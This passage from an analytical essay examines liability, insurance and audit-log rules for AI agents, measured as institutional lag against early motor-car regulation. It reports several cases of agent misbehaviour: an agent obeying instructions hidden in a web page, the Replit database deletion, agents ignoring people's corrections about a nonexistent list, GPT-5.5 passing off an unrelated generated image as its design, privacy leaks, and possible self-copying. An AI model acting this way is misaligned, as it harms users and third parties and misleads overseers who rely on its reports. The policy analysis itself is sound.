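The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is hard when the developer holds most of the evidence, so the directive lightens the burden in several ways:

1. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to present it in an understandable form.
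2. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A missing log can count if the law required one.
3. If a claim is still excessively difficult because of its technical complexity, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or its link to the damage is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works.
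4. The defendant can present evidence against any of these presumptions.

Several other provisions suit agents well. Developers remain liable for defects that arise from updates they control. They also remain fully liable when a criminal contributes to the harm, so if an agent is defective because it obeys instructions hidden in a web page, its developer can't reduce its liability by blaming whoever wrote the instructions. Developers also can't use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person.

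The directive mainly covers manufacturers, so a landlord who only uses someone else's agent would face a claim under national negligence law. A business that substantially modifies an agent and puts it into service becomes its manufacturer. Courts may have to decide whether connecting a general-purpose agent to a boiler is a substantial modification. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

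The most important defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers could try to use it because they often can't predict how a model will behave. But under the directive's preamble, manufacturers are responsible for products designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour. A court could therefore accept the defence because the particular failure was undiscoverable, or reject it because the risk of some such failure was well known.

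In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of information about high-risk systems and presume a link between someone's fault and what the AI did. Under many national laws, it could have helped people claim for purely financial losses, which product liability does not cover. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

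### California's AB 316

California legislated before the problem had appeared in its courts. Under AB 316, which became law in October 2025, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

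The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which a defendant had won with this argument. The best example it found of a defendant trying it was Air Canada. Business groups worried that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to make clear that defendants could still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

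Under AB 316, a developer can't blame the agent's autonomy but can make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The law also doesn't make claims easier to prove or specify how several defendants should share the cost. It is an example of a law passed before harm occurred, but a fairly easy one, because courts would probably have rejected the autonomy argument anyway.

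### Proposals in Congress

The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that American law covers agents that act against their instructions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Relying on liability also makes it more urgent to decide who pays, and Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*) expects a conflict over that question.

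In Congress, a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft released in December 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this an ambitious liability regime. They also note that most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress had passed it that month, most would not have taken effect until mid-2028. The word "unintended" could cause disputes, because an agent that carries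 out a badly worded order exactly may surprise its user without having malfunctioned.

The draft would leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier Senate draft would have given AI companies a duty of care and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Overriding those laws could replace differing state rules with one national standard, but it could also remove protections that states had already adopted.

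### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Businesses often rely on general liability insurance to pay damages. Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover some of the harm it causes. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Generative AI produces text, code or other content, and most current agents depend on it.

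The broadest of these exclusions removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A business with this exclusion might have no cover if the AI agent controlling its heating caused a flood. A narrower exclusion leaves injuries and property damage covered. General liability policies already exclude most losses of electronic data, so a company whose agent deletes a client's database usually needs cyber or professional insurance.

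Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. A chatbot that stays at 95 per cent still makes mistakes, and a customer like Moffatt could win a claim over one of them that the policy would not cover.

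The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Companies must have outsiders test their agents at least every three months, including for harmful answers, invented information and unsafe use of tools. They must also keep records, plan for failures and name the people responsible. An independent auditor checks the controls, and a certificate lasts a year.

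AIUC uses the test results to help decide whether to insure an agent and on what terms. In February 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1 certification. No law requires the certificate or the policy, so only companies that want this kind of cover have to meet AIUC-1. An insurer that pays claims has good reason to test carefully, but a new company also needs customers, which may discourage it from setting a demanding standard.

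### Setting prices without a claims record

Nobody has a long record of claims involving AI agents. Insurers can count incidents in the news, but news reports rarely include how many agents were working safely or what the losses cost. Estimates of the claim rate are also imprecise when there are few claims. If claims occur independently, the typical error is about 32 per cent with ten claims and about 10 per cent with 100. Actuaries have traditionally wanted about 1,082 claims before relying fully on an observed rate.

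A year without claims is weak evidence of low risk too. If an insurer covers 300 similar agents for a year and none causes a loss, the true annual loss rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If a loss costs $1 million on average, the expected cost per agent could be from almost nothing to $10,000 a year.

Massachusetts car insurers had a similar problem in 1927 and set more accurate prices by pooling several years of claims. Agent insurers could also pool claims, but a developer may replace a model within months, making older claims a poor guide to the new one. Tests can partly replace claims data by measuring how often an agent fails under chosen conditions, but they don't measure how often customers will create those conditions or how much each failure will cost.

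Losses may also occur together. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 in a year. The expected total is $10 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer will pay between about $8 million and $12 million in most years. If all the businesses use the same model and fail only when a shared fault affects them all, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but will owe $1 billion about once in a century. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. A bad software update can cause simultaneous losses among agents much more easily than ordinary driving can among cars.

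### Strict liability, negligence or compulsory insurance

Supporters of strict liability want developers to pay for harm even if they were careful. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, without requiring victims to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The economic argument is that a developer who pays for all the harm will consider how widely to release a model as well as how carefully to build it. Suppose each task earns a developer $1 but causes $2 of expected harm that reasonable care can't prevent. A careful developer could keep selling the service under negligence law, but would lose an average of $1 per task under strict liability.

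The threat of liability is weaker for the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion can't pay $100 billion in damages, so it has little more to lose from a disaster that size than from a $10 billion one. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of uninsurable catastrophe. The company would then pay while it still could, but courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened.

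Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Under a negligence rule, internal research that reveals a danger can become evidence against the company that did it, which gives companies a reason not to look. Strict liability weakens that incentive, but companies would still want to keep bad results from claimants. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with government or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

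One advantage of negligence law is that it already applies to everyone. It doesn't hold a small deployer liable for an unforeseeable failure, and courts can adapt it as agents change. But that flexibility makes rulings hard for businesses and victims to predict, because nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires for many uses of agents. Claimants also need evidence that defendants hold. Standards such as AIUC-1 could make "reasonable care" more specific, as traffic rules did for drivers.

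Compulsory insurance would deal most directly with defendants who can't pay. An insurer could also demand tighter permissions or charge more for risky agents, which might prevent some harm. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the Commission didn't adopt the plan. The strongest objection is that a government can't usefully require a policy that few insurers will sell at an affordable price, and that agents have no equivalent of car registration that would let officials check who is insured. A requirement limited to licensed uses, such as medicine or finance, would be easier to enforce.

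If victims must sue, none of these rules will help with very small losses. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a newspaper columnist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. It also discusses no-fault compensation as a quicker way to help people harmed by agents. A no-fault fund could repay small losses without working out who caused them, but it would need rules against false claims. It would also do little to prevent mistakes unless companies with worse records paid more into it.

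### Dating the two lags

For fault, a reasonable range for point a is from July 2025, when the Replit deletion happened, to June 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two later incidents involving OpenAI, one at the software repository RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

The basic rule that a business is liable for its own carelessness existed long before then, so it did not lag. Europe's product liability rules for injuries and personal data start to apply 6 to 17 months after point a. Point b has not arrived for purely financial losses or for harm that passes through several companies' agents. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the American proposals were still drafts or bills in December.

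The lag in compensating victims needs its own starting date. The earliest reasonable point a is January 2026, when the standard exclusions allowed American insurers to withdraw cover. By December there was no general insurance requirement or compensation fund for agents, so the lag had lasted at most 11 months. It may not have begun at all, because an exclusion shows only that a victim might go unpaid. A series of court judgments that deployers could not pay would be much stronger evidence of need, and would put point a later.

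## Logs of what AI agents do

A claim over an agent's mistake depends on evidence of what the agent did, and often the only evidence is what the software saved at the time. A car's event data recorder only needs to cover the seconds around a crash. An agent may work for hours and cause harm that nobody notices for weeks, so its log has to cover the whole task.

### What an audit log has to contain

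In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, published a framework, commissioned by the Australian government, for systems in which several agents work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends "execution-chain logging", a record of each agent's actions, its messages to other agents, its intermediate results and the context it worked from. An investigator also needs to know who authorised the work and whether anyone has changed the record.

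| Part of the log | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction | What did the user ask for? |
| The agent instance, or particular running copy | Which of several identical agents acted? |
| Its authority, with limits and expiry date | Who allowed this, and did they allow this much? |
| Each tool call and its result | What did the agent do, and what information did it get back? |
| Each hand-off to another agent | What did one agent ask the other to do? |
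| Protection against alteration | Has anyone edited the record since? |

A common way to protect a log is to store a short fingerprint with each entry, calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should regularly give the latest one to an outsider. This method reveals later changes, but it can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded every action.

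### A log with one gap

Suppose an employee named Berg tells a company's planning agent to book flights to Oslo for everyone attending a meeting. The planning agent finds out who is going and passes the order to a booking agent that a travel agency runs. This is the log:

| Step | Agent instance | Authority | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner 7f2 | From Berg: read the meeting list | Looked up who is attending | 4 names |
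| 2 | Planner 7f2 | From Berg: order flights for those attending | Sent the order to Booker c19 | Booker accepted; message text not saved |
| 3 | Booker c19 | From Planner 7f2: spend up to $20,000 | Bought tickets from the airline | 40 non-refundable tickets for $18,000 |

The ticket count went wrong somewhere between the meeting list and the airline. The planner may have ordered 40 tickets, or it may have ordered 4 and the booker misread the message. The message could also have been ambiguous, such as a request for "4 0-bag fares". The company is probably at fault if the planner ordered 40, and the travel agency if the booker misread a clear order, but the log is consistent with either explanation.

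Running the agents again would show only what could have happened, because they can behave differently from the same starting point. Asking the agents to explain themselves is no better, as the Replit deletion showed.

### Failures that are hard to trace

Reid and colleagues point out that investigators can have a complete log and still struggle to identify the decisive step. Sometimes there isn't one, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records can help investigators find a decisive step if there is one, but harm from the combined actions can only be traced to the whole group of agents.

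They also describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, then created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

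The error spread partly through a file, without any message between agents, so a log of messages alone would have missed that step. To trace it, an investigator would need to know which agent created the file and on what evidence.

### How many organisations can audit their agents

The October 2026 survey in which 70 per cent of organisations said they had dropped some human approvals also asked about records. Zorz reports that 84 per cent of respondents said, when asked in general terms, that they could see how their AI systems access data and other systems. Only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) says that Illumio, a security company, published the survey and that the respondents came from ten markets.

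In a survey by Palo Alto Networks, another security company, 40 per cent of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*). In finance, which has long kept records for regulators, the figure was 46 per cent, the highest of any industry surveyed. Financial firms may have worse logs, or they may find more gaps because they try to reconstruct events more often.

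Pogorelec also reports a likely cause, which is that 53 per cent of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. The log then shows a real person's name and may look complete, but an investigator can't tell whether the engineer or the agent made a change. In the Oslo example, the agent column would read "Berg" at every step.

Companies may not know which agents they have. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, fewer than half of the more than 300 security executives covered could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they had authority to do.

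All three companies sell security products, but the respondents were judging their own organisations, which may have made them too generous. The drop from 84 to 49 per cent suggests that people answer general questions overconfidently. Reid and colleagues recommend a test that would be a better measure. Reviewers try to reconstruct a sample of completed tasks from the records, and the organisation measures how accurate they are and how long they take.

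### What developers disclose

Deployers can log only what their products let them see. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions along with visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning but no detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many agents sold to businesses, public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

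A product may show the user a trace of an agent's work without saving it, protecting it or recording who authorised the work, so a trace on screen is not enough to serve as an audit log. The reasoning in a trace is also imperfect evidence, because it does not always match what led the model to act.

Outsiders have even less information about what agents do. Six of the 30 agents presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A shop's log may therefore record an agent as a normal customer. Developers had published no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, which covered matters such as testing and known incidents.

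Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so some agents may keep better records than their developers describe. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

### The EU AI Act's duties

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and incidents for "high-risk" AI systems. It uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

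| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to finding risks and monitoring its operation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, 10 days if someone died, or 2 days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure |

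Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Article 12 describes what logs are for, but it lists the entries they must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It doesn't specifically mention hand-offs between agents. A provider might therefore argue that the Oslo log would be good enough, although a regulator could reply that the log doesn't let anyone monitor the system properly.

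Six months is also short. Someone injured by a defective product in the EU normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, so a company could lawfully delete the log before the claim began.

Whether the rules cover an agent depends mainly on what it is used for. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but a flight-booking agent would not, nor would a coding agent like the one that deleted Lemkin's database.

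The logging duties were due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them on 27 July to give companies and regulators more time to prepare. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the high-risk obligations will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the date for AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts as 2 August 2028. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter of the act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the same dates.

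Since August 2025 the act has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Nearly all the agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so this requirement could cover many of them indirectly. But it applies to the company that makes the model, which may know little about what happened inside a customer's business.

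Reid and colleagues say that public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that have already become public, often the most dramatic ones. Companies regularly find smaller failures in their own agents, but they have nowhere to share what they find and worry that sharing it would hurt their reputations.

### Logs for chains of agents

The framework's proposals depend on how much control the organisations have over one another. A company that runs every agent can give each instance its own identity and link it to a named owner. It can also replace free-text messages between agents with fixed-field forms. In the Oslo example, a field for the number of tickets would have preserved the missing evidence and made the booking agent less likely to misread the order. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards exist for linking agents to accountable people. The voluntary standard AIUC-1 already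 requires execution-chain logging.

Records usually stop at a company's boundary, and the planner's owner can't inspect the travel agency's systems. Under the framework, companies that agree to common rules would share an identity system and a log that every participant can check for alterations. Each company would sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the company to its account and makes it difficult to offer a different one later, though it doesn't prove that the action happened. If the planner's signed record showed an order for 4 tickets and the booker's showed 40, an investigator would know to examine the exchange between the two agents.

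Agents that meet on the open internet may share no rules. No organisation can make all of them carry an identity, so an agent that causes trouble can return under another name. Researchers studying Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. The framework suggests voluntary identity standards, but the people with the most reason to stay anonymous will not adopt them.

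These controls come from existing research and industry practice, and the framework does not include a trial of them together. The proposals for a single company are the most convincing because that company can adopt them all and check the results.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete log can be dangerous to keep because it may contain private emails, medical details and customer lists. It could also show an employer everything a worker asked the agent for. Someone who stole the log would get much of what the agent had read.

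Telling agents to leave out confidential material does not work reliably. Reid and colleagues cite research in which models leaked private information in roughly 40 per cent of tests on summarising meetings, even with explicit privacy instructions. A stronger method is to give the agent placeholders, such as "customer ID", and have separate software insert the real values when it sends the message. The log can record the placeholders, and only an authorised investigator would need the values. But this works better for names and account numbers than for a sensitive paragraph in an email.

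The log does not have to name the person behind an agent either. In the system that Chan and colleagues propose, a credential could show only that a real person is responsible.

Companies that share a log also have trade secrets to protect. Each could keep the full text of its own entries and put only their fingerprints in the shared log. In a dispute, it would hand over the relevant entries, and the others could check them against the fingerprints. Personal data would also be easier to delete when the law requires it, because removing the text would leave the chain of fingerprints intact. But the deleted evidence would be lost, and privacy law may require deletion before a victim knows they have a claim.

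Developers may also show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, because competitors can use the detailed version to train their own systems. This is a weaker reason for withholding records of tool calls, which usually reveal more about the customer's business than about the model.

### Why cheap records are still incomplete

Carmakers needed sensors, memory and reserve power to record a crash. An agent's actions are already messages between programs, and saving them costs very little. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each log entry takes 10 kilobytes. A year of logs would fill less than 4 gigabytes and cost under a dollar to store for a year at two cents per gigabyte per month. Entries with screenshots might take a hundred times as much space, but a year's storage would still cost less than $100.

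Connecting the records is harder than storing them. One manufacturer can put the whole recorder in a car, but several companies may each hold part of the evidence about an agent. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* notes that no single company has clear responsibility, so each can easily save only what it needs to fix its own software.

Separating an agent's actions from an engineer's also means changing the accounts that existing systems use. According to Pogorelec, revoking a credential can disrupt services that depend on it, so security and engineering teams have to arrange replacement access. This is harder if nobody documented who owns the credential or what relies on it.

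A log often benefits someone other than the company that keeps it. A victim needs the log to prove a claim, while the company may be handing over evidence against itself. Under the EU's product liability rules, a missing log can help the claimant if the law required one, but the law doesn't require logs for most agents. A careful company still has reasons to keep good records, since they can clear it of blame and show what to fix, but these reasons are weaker for a company that expects to be at fault.

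### Dating the lag

A reasonable range for point a is July 2025 to early 2026, the same as for permissions, because the access that let agents cause harm also made it necessary to trace what they did. Agents were spreading quickly by then. Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024–2025.

European legislators wrote the logging rule for high-risk uses in 2024, before point a. On the original timetable, it would have applied to stand-alone systems 7 to 13 months after point a. With the postponement, it will apply to those systems 23 to 29 months after point a, and to AI in products 31 to 37 months after. These lags are still far shorter than the lag for the American file of fatal crashes.

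Most agents fall outside these rules, so for them point b depends on what companies do voluntarily. If point b requires half of organisations to be able to audit every action, Illumio's figure of 49 per cent was just short of it in October 2026, 9 to 15 months after point a. The figure was far below nine in ten, a threshold similar to the one for driver licences. Logs that can be linked across companies will probably take longer, because they need a shared way to identify agents as well as better records.

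## How AI agents differ from cars, and other accounts of the delay

So far the delays for AI agents have lasted months, while most of the car's lasted decades. Several of the agent delays have not ended, so their final length is unknown. Some differences between agents and cars suggest shorter delays, and others suggest longer ones.

### Changing software instead of roads

A county had to buy land and move earth to make a bend safe at 40 miles an hour, whereas a developer can change within hours what an agent may do on every copy it hosts. The developer can also run one model under different rules for different people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply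 for access to Mythos. This works much like a classified driving licence, which took decades to reach every American state.

Software is easier to update than roads are to rebuild. This should shorten the lag for AI agents, but by less than the contrast suggests, because updates remove only the delay that comes from construction. Driving tests and compulsory insurance required no construction, yet they took longer than basic surfacing of the main roads. Updates also reach only software that somebody still maintains, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A company under commercial pressure can also loosen a control as quickly as it added one.

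### Few developers, many deployers

Road rules needed the agreement of dozens of state legislatures. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index depend on models from three companies, so a safeguard in those models reaches most of the market without legislation. Visa and Mastercard also set rules for agent payments quickly by using contracts they already had.

This should shorten the lag for dangers that look the same everywhere, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in a web page. It helps much less with permissions, because a developer doesn't know how much a particular firm's booking agent should be allowed to spend. Thousands of deployers have to decide for themselves, and many leave access broad.

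Relying on developers also creates a conflict of interest. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that the companies building agents should not own or operate the legal systems that govern them, because nobody should judge their own case. A developer may act sooner on failures that embarrass it than on those that harm third parties.

### Borders and copies

Cars crossed state lines, but a car in Ohio was physically there, and the police could stop it. An AI agent can run on a server in one country for a user in another and buy from a shop in a third. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) observes that technologies that increase cross-border dealings create doubt about whose rules apply and can put people under inconsistent ones. Railways did this before the internet. According to Blycha and colleagues, a payments association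 reported in July 2026 that Asia-Pacific had no agreed standard on who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate.

Borders will therefore probably lengthen the lag for liability and for logs that several companies share. Developers may sometimes find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to maintain several versions, which would partly offset this.

A new copy of an agent needs only computing power, whereas each new car needed steel, labour and a number plate. Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Easy copying makes agents harder to identify, as on Moltbook, and lets one fault appear in thousands of places at once. But a correction can also reach thousands of copies together, whereas careless drivers each had to learn separately.

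### A technology that keeps changing

Cars improved after the first road laws, but agents are improving much faster. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compared each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work was at least as good.

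The best score was 2.5 per cent in October 2025. By July 2026 it was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Part of the early rise came from better working conditions rather than better models. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work. The testers allowed $150 per project for the best model and $50 for the others. The gain is still real, because deployers can use the same aids.

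The sixteenfold rise in success, from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent, is also a fall in failures from 97.5 to 58.7 per cent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

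Even with those limits, such fast improvement should start new lags. People give more authority to agents that do better work, and each extension can create a new need. Suppose a regulator had drafted a rule in October 2025 assuming that customers would check everything an agent produced, since nearly all of it was unacceptable. Thirteen months later, about two projects in five were good enough to accept, and customers had much less reason to check. The 18-month delay in the draft SAFE AI Act is longer than those 13 months.

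Better agents can also fail in ways that are harder to see. In one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It built a crude three-dimensional model but used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from that model. According to the Center for AI Safety, a reviewer had to open the project and inspect its geometry to catch this. A customer who looked only at the picture would have needed a log of how the agent made it to notice the problem.

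A $500 limit on an agent's spending suits weak and strong agents equally well, because it restricts their authority regardless of their ability. Rules that depend on what agents can't yet do will need replacing much sooner.

### How fast agents are spreading

American vehicle registrations rose eighteenfold between 1908 and 1916, so very rapid spread is not unique to AI. No official register counts agents the way states counted cars, so the best figure for 2026 is an indirect one, the fourfold rise in monthly MCP downloads by July. The table is based on the assumption that this growth took six or seven months, and its vehicle figures come from the Federal Highway Administration.

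| Measure | Period | Growth | Average time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| US motor vehicles | 1900–1908 | 25 times | 21 months |
| US motor vehicles | 1908–1916 | 18 times | 23 months |
| US motor vehicles | 1916–1924 | 5 times | 42 months |
| Monthly MCP downloads | Early 2026 to July 2026 | 4 times | 3 to 3.5 months |

At the 2026 rate, MCP downloads would grow eighteenfold in a little over a year instead of eight years. But a growth rate can mislead. The number of vehicles grew at its fastest rate in 1900–1908, yet the country gained only 190,000, compared with 14 million in 1916–1924. Most of the harm came after the growth rate had fallen.

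An MCP download is a much looser measure than a car registration. A registration recorded one machine that its owner had paid a good deal for and would probably keep for years. A downloaded kit can sit unused or run thousands of agents, and each agent may work for a minute or all day. The number of payments, deletions and messages that agents carry out would be a closer match for miles driven, but companies rarely publish it.

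Surveys of organisations show more limited use of agents, at least until recently. Blycha and colleagues cite a July 2025 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, in which only 2 per cent of 1,500 large organisations had fully scaled up their use of agents. Over the previous year, the share that trusted fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43 to 27 per cent. By October 2026, most organisations in Illumio's survey had dropped some human approvals. The surveys used different questions, so they don't show a trend. But both findings can be true if many organisations give agents wide powers in a few places before using them more widely.

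### Slow adoption as breathing space

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known argument that institutions have time to adapt. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation by organisations and the law. A breakthrough can speed up the first stage while leaving the others almost as slow as before.

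The argument depends on the view that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, and add that many people and institutions can intervene between AI's development and its effect on society. They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on a given day. In 2024 most American doctors in one survey used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12 per cent used it to help with a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

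This view already allows for rapid gains in capability, so the sharp rise on the Remote Labor Index does not refute it. Stronger evidence against it would be organisations restructuring their work around agents within a few years.

Slow adoption may still give regulators less time than it seems to, because a technology can start causing harm long before it transforms an economy. Cars were killing people while most Americans still travelled by other means, and one Replit customer lost a live database when few large companies had adopted agents widely. Ogburn's point a depends on when harmful use becomes common enough to need a rule, which may be early in the adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

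Their explanation for slow adoption also applies to the rules, since institutions that take decades to adopt a useful machine may take as long to regulate it. Their example of slow adoption is American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the need to modernise it is obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has removed one source of delay. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers to become affordable and meanwhile learned a little at work or from friends. A new AI capability can reach users as soon as the developer releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

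Rules on agents' permissions and logs would be consistent with their position. A review on the legal website Jotwell explains that they object to aggressive laws against the dangers of future superintelligence, but not to laws on harms from present systems and their near successors.

### The pacing problem

Writers on technology law use "pacing problem" for the idea that innovation is increasingly outrunning law, as *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) explains. This claim is stronger than Ogburn's because it describes a gap that keeps widening, whereas his lags begin and end. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) applies the idea to robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. Liu argues that public institutions must observe a technology's effects, interpret them and respond, and that deployment is much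 faster than this process.

A related idea is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change early on, when people can't foresee its effects, but hard to change once those effects are clear and institutions have grown around it. *The Moral Check* (2026) describes lagging AI governance in these terms and argues for building moral judgement into systems beforehand instead of speeding up oversight afterwards. Software updates make it easier to change a single product late, but they help less with a shared protocol, because thousands of programs may depend on its old behaviour.

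*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that major agent products launched without any binding standard written for agents, and that the EU AI Act and the main voluntary frameworks did not mention agents. This is evidence of a gap, but a law can cover something it doesn't name, as negligence law covered cars. The paper is more persuasive when it argues that some technical defences assume coordination that nobody has organised. If so, the problem is partly a mismatch between defences and institutions, and it would remain even if lawmakers moved faster.

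Measured in years, the lags in this history do not support the idea of a steadily widening gap. Workmen's compensation took about half a century and driving tests 35 to 46 years, but crash reporting for automated driving took about three. The pacing problem looks more serious when lags are measured by how much use grew. During the lag for driver licences, the number of vehicles doubled three to nine times, depending on the starting date. The lag for agent permissions had lasted 11 to 17 months by December 2026. If agent use doubled every 3 to 3.5 months throughout, it doubled three to six times in that period. In that case, use could grow as much during a delay of little more than a year as during one that lasted decades.

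This calculation relies heavily on one series of download figures, and growth has probably been less steady than it assumes. Still, it suggests that a shorter lag is not necessarily a smaller problem.

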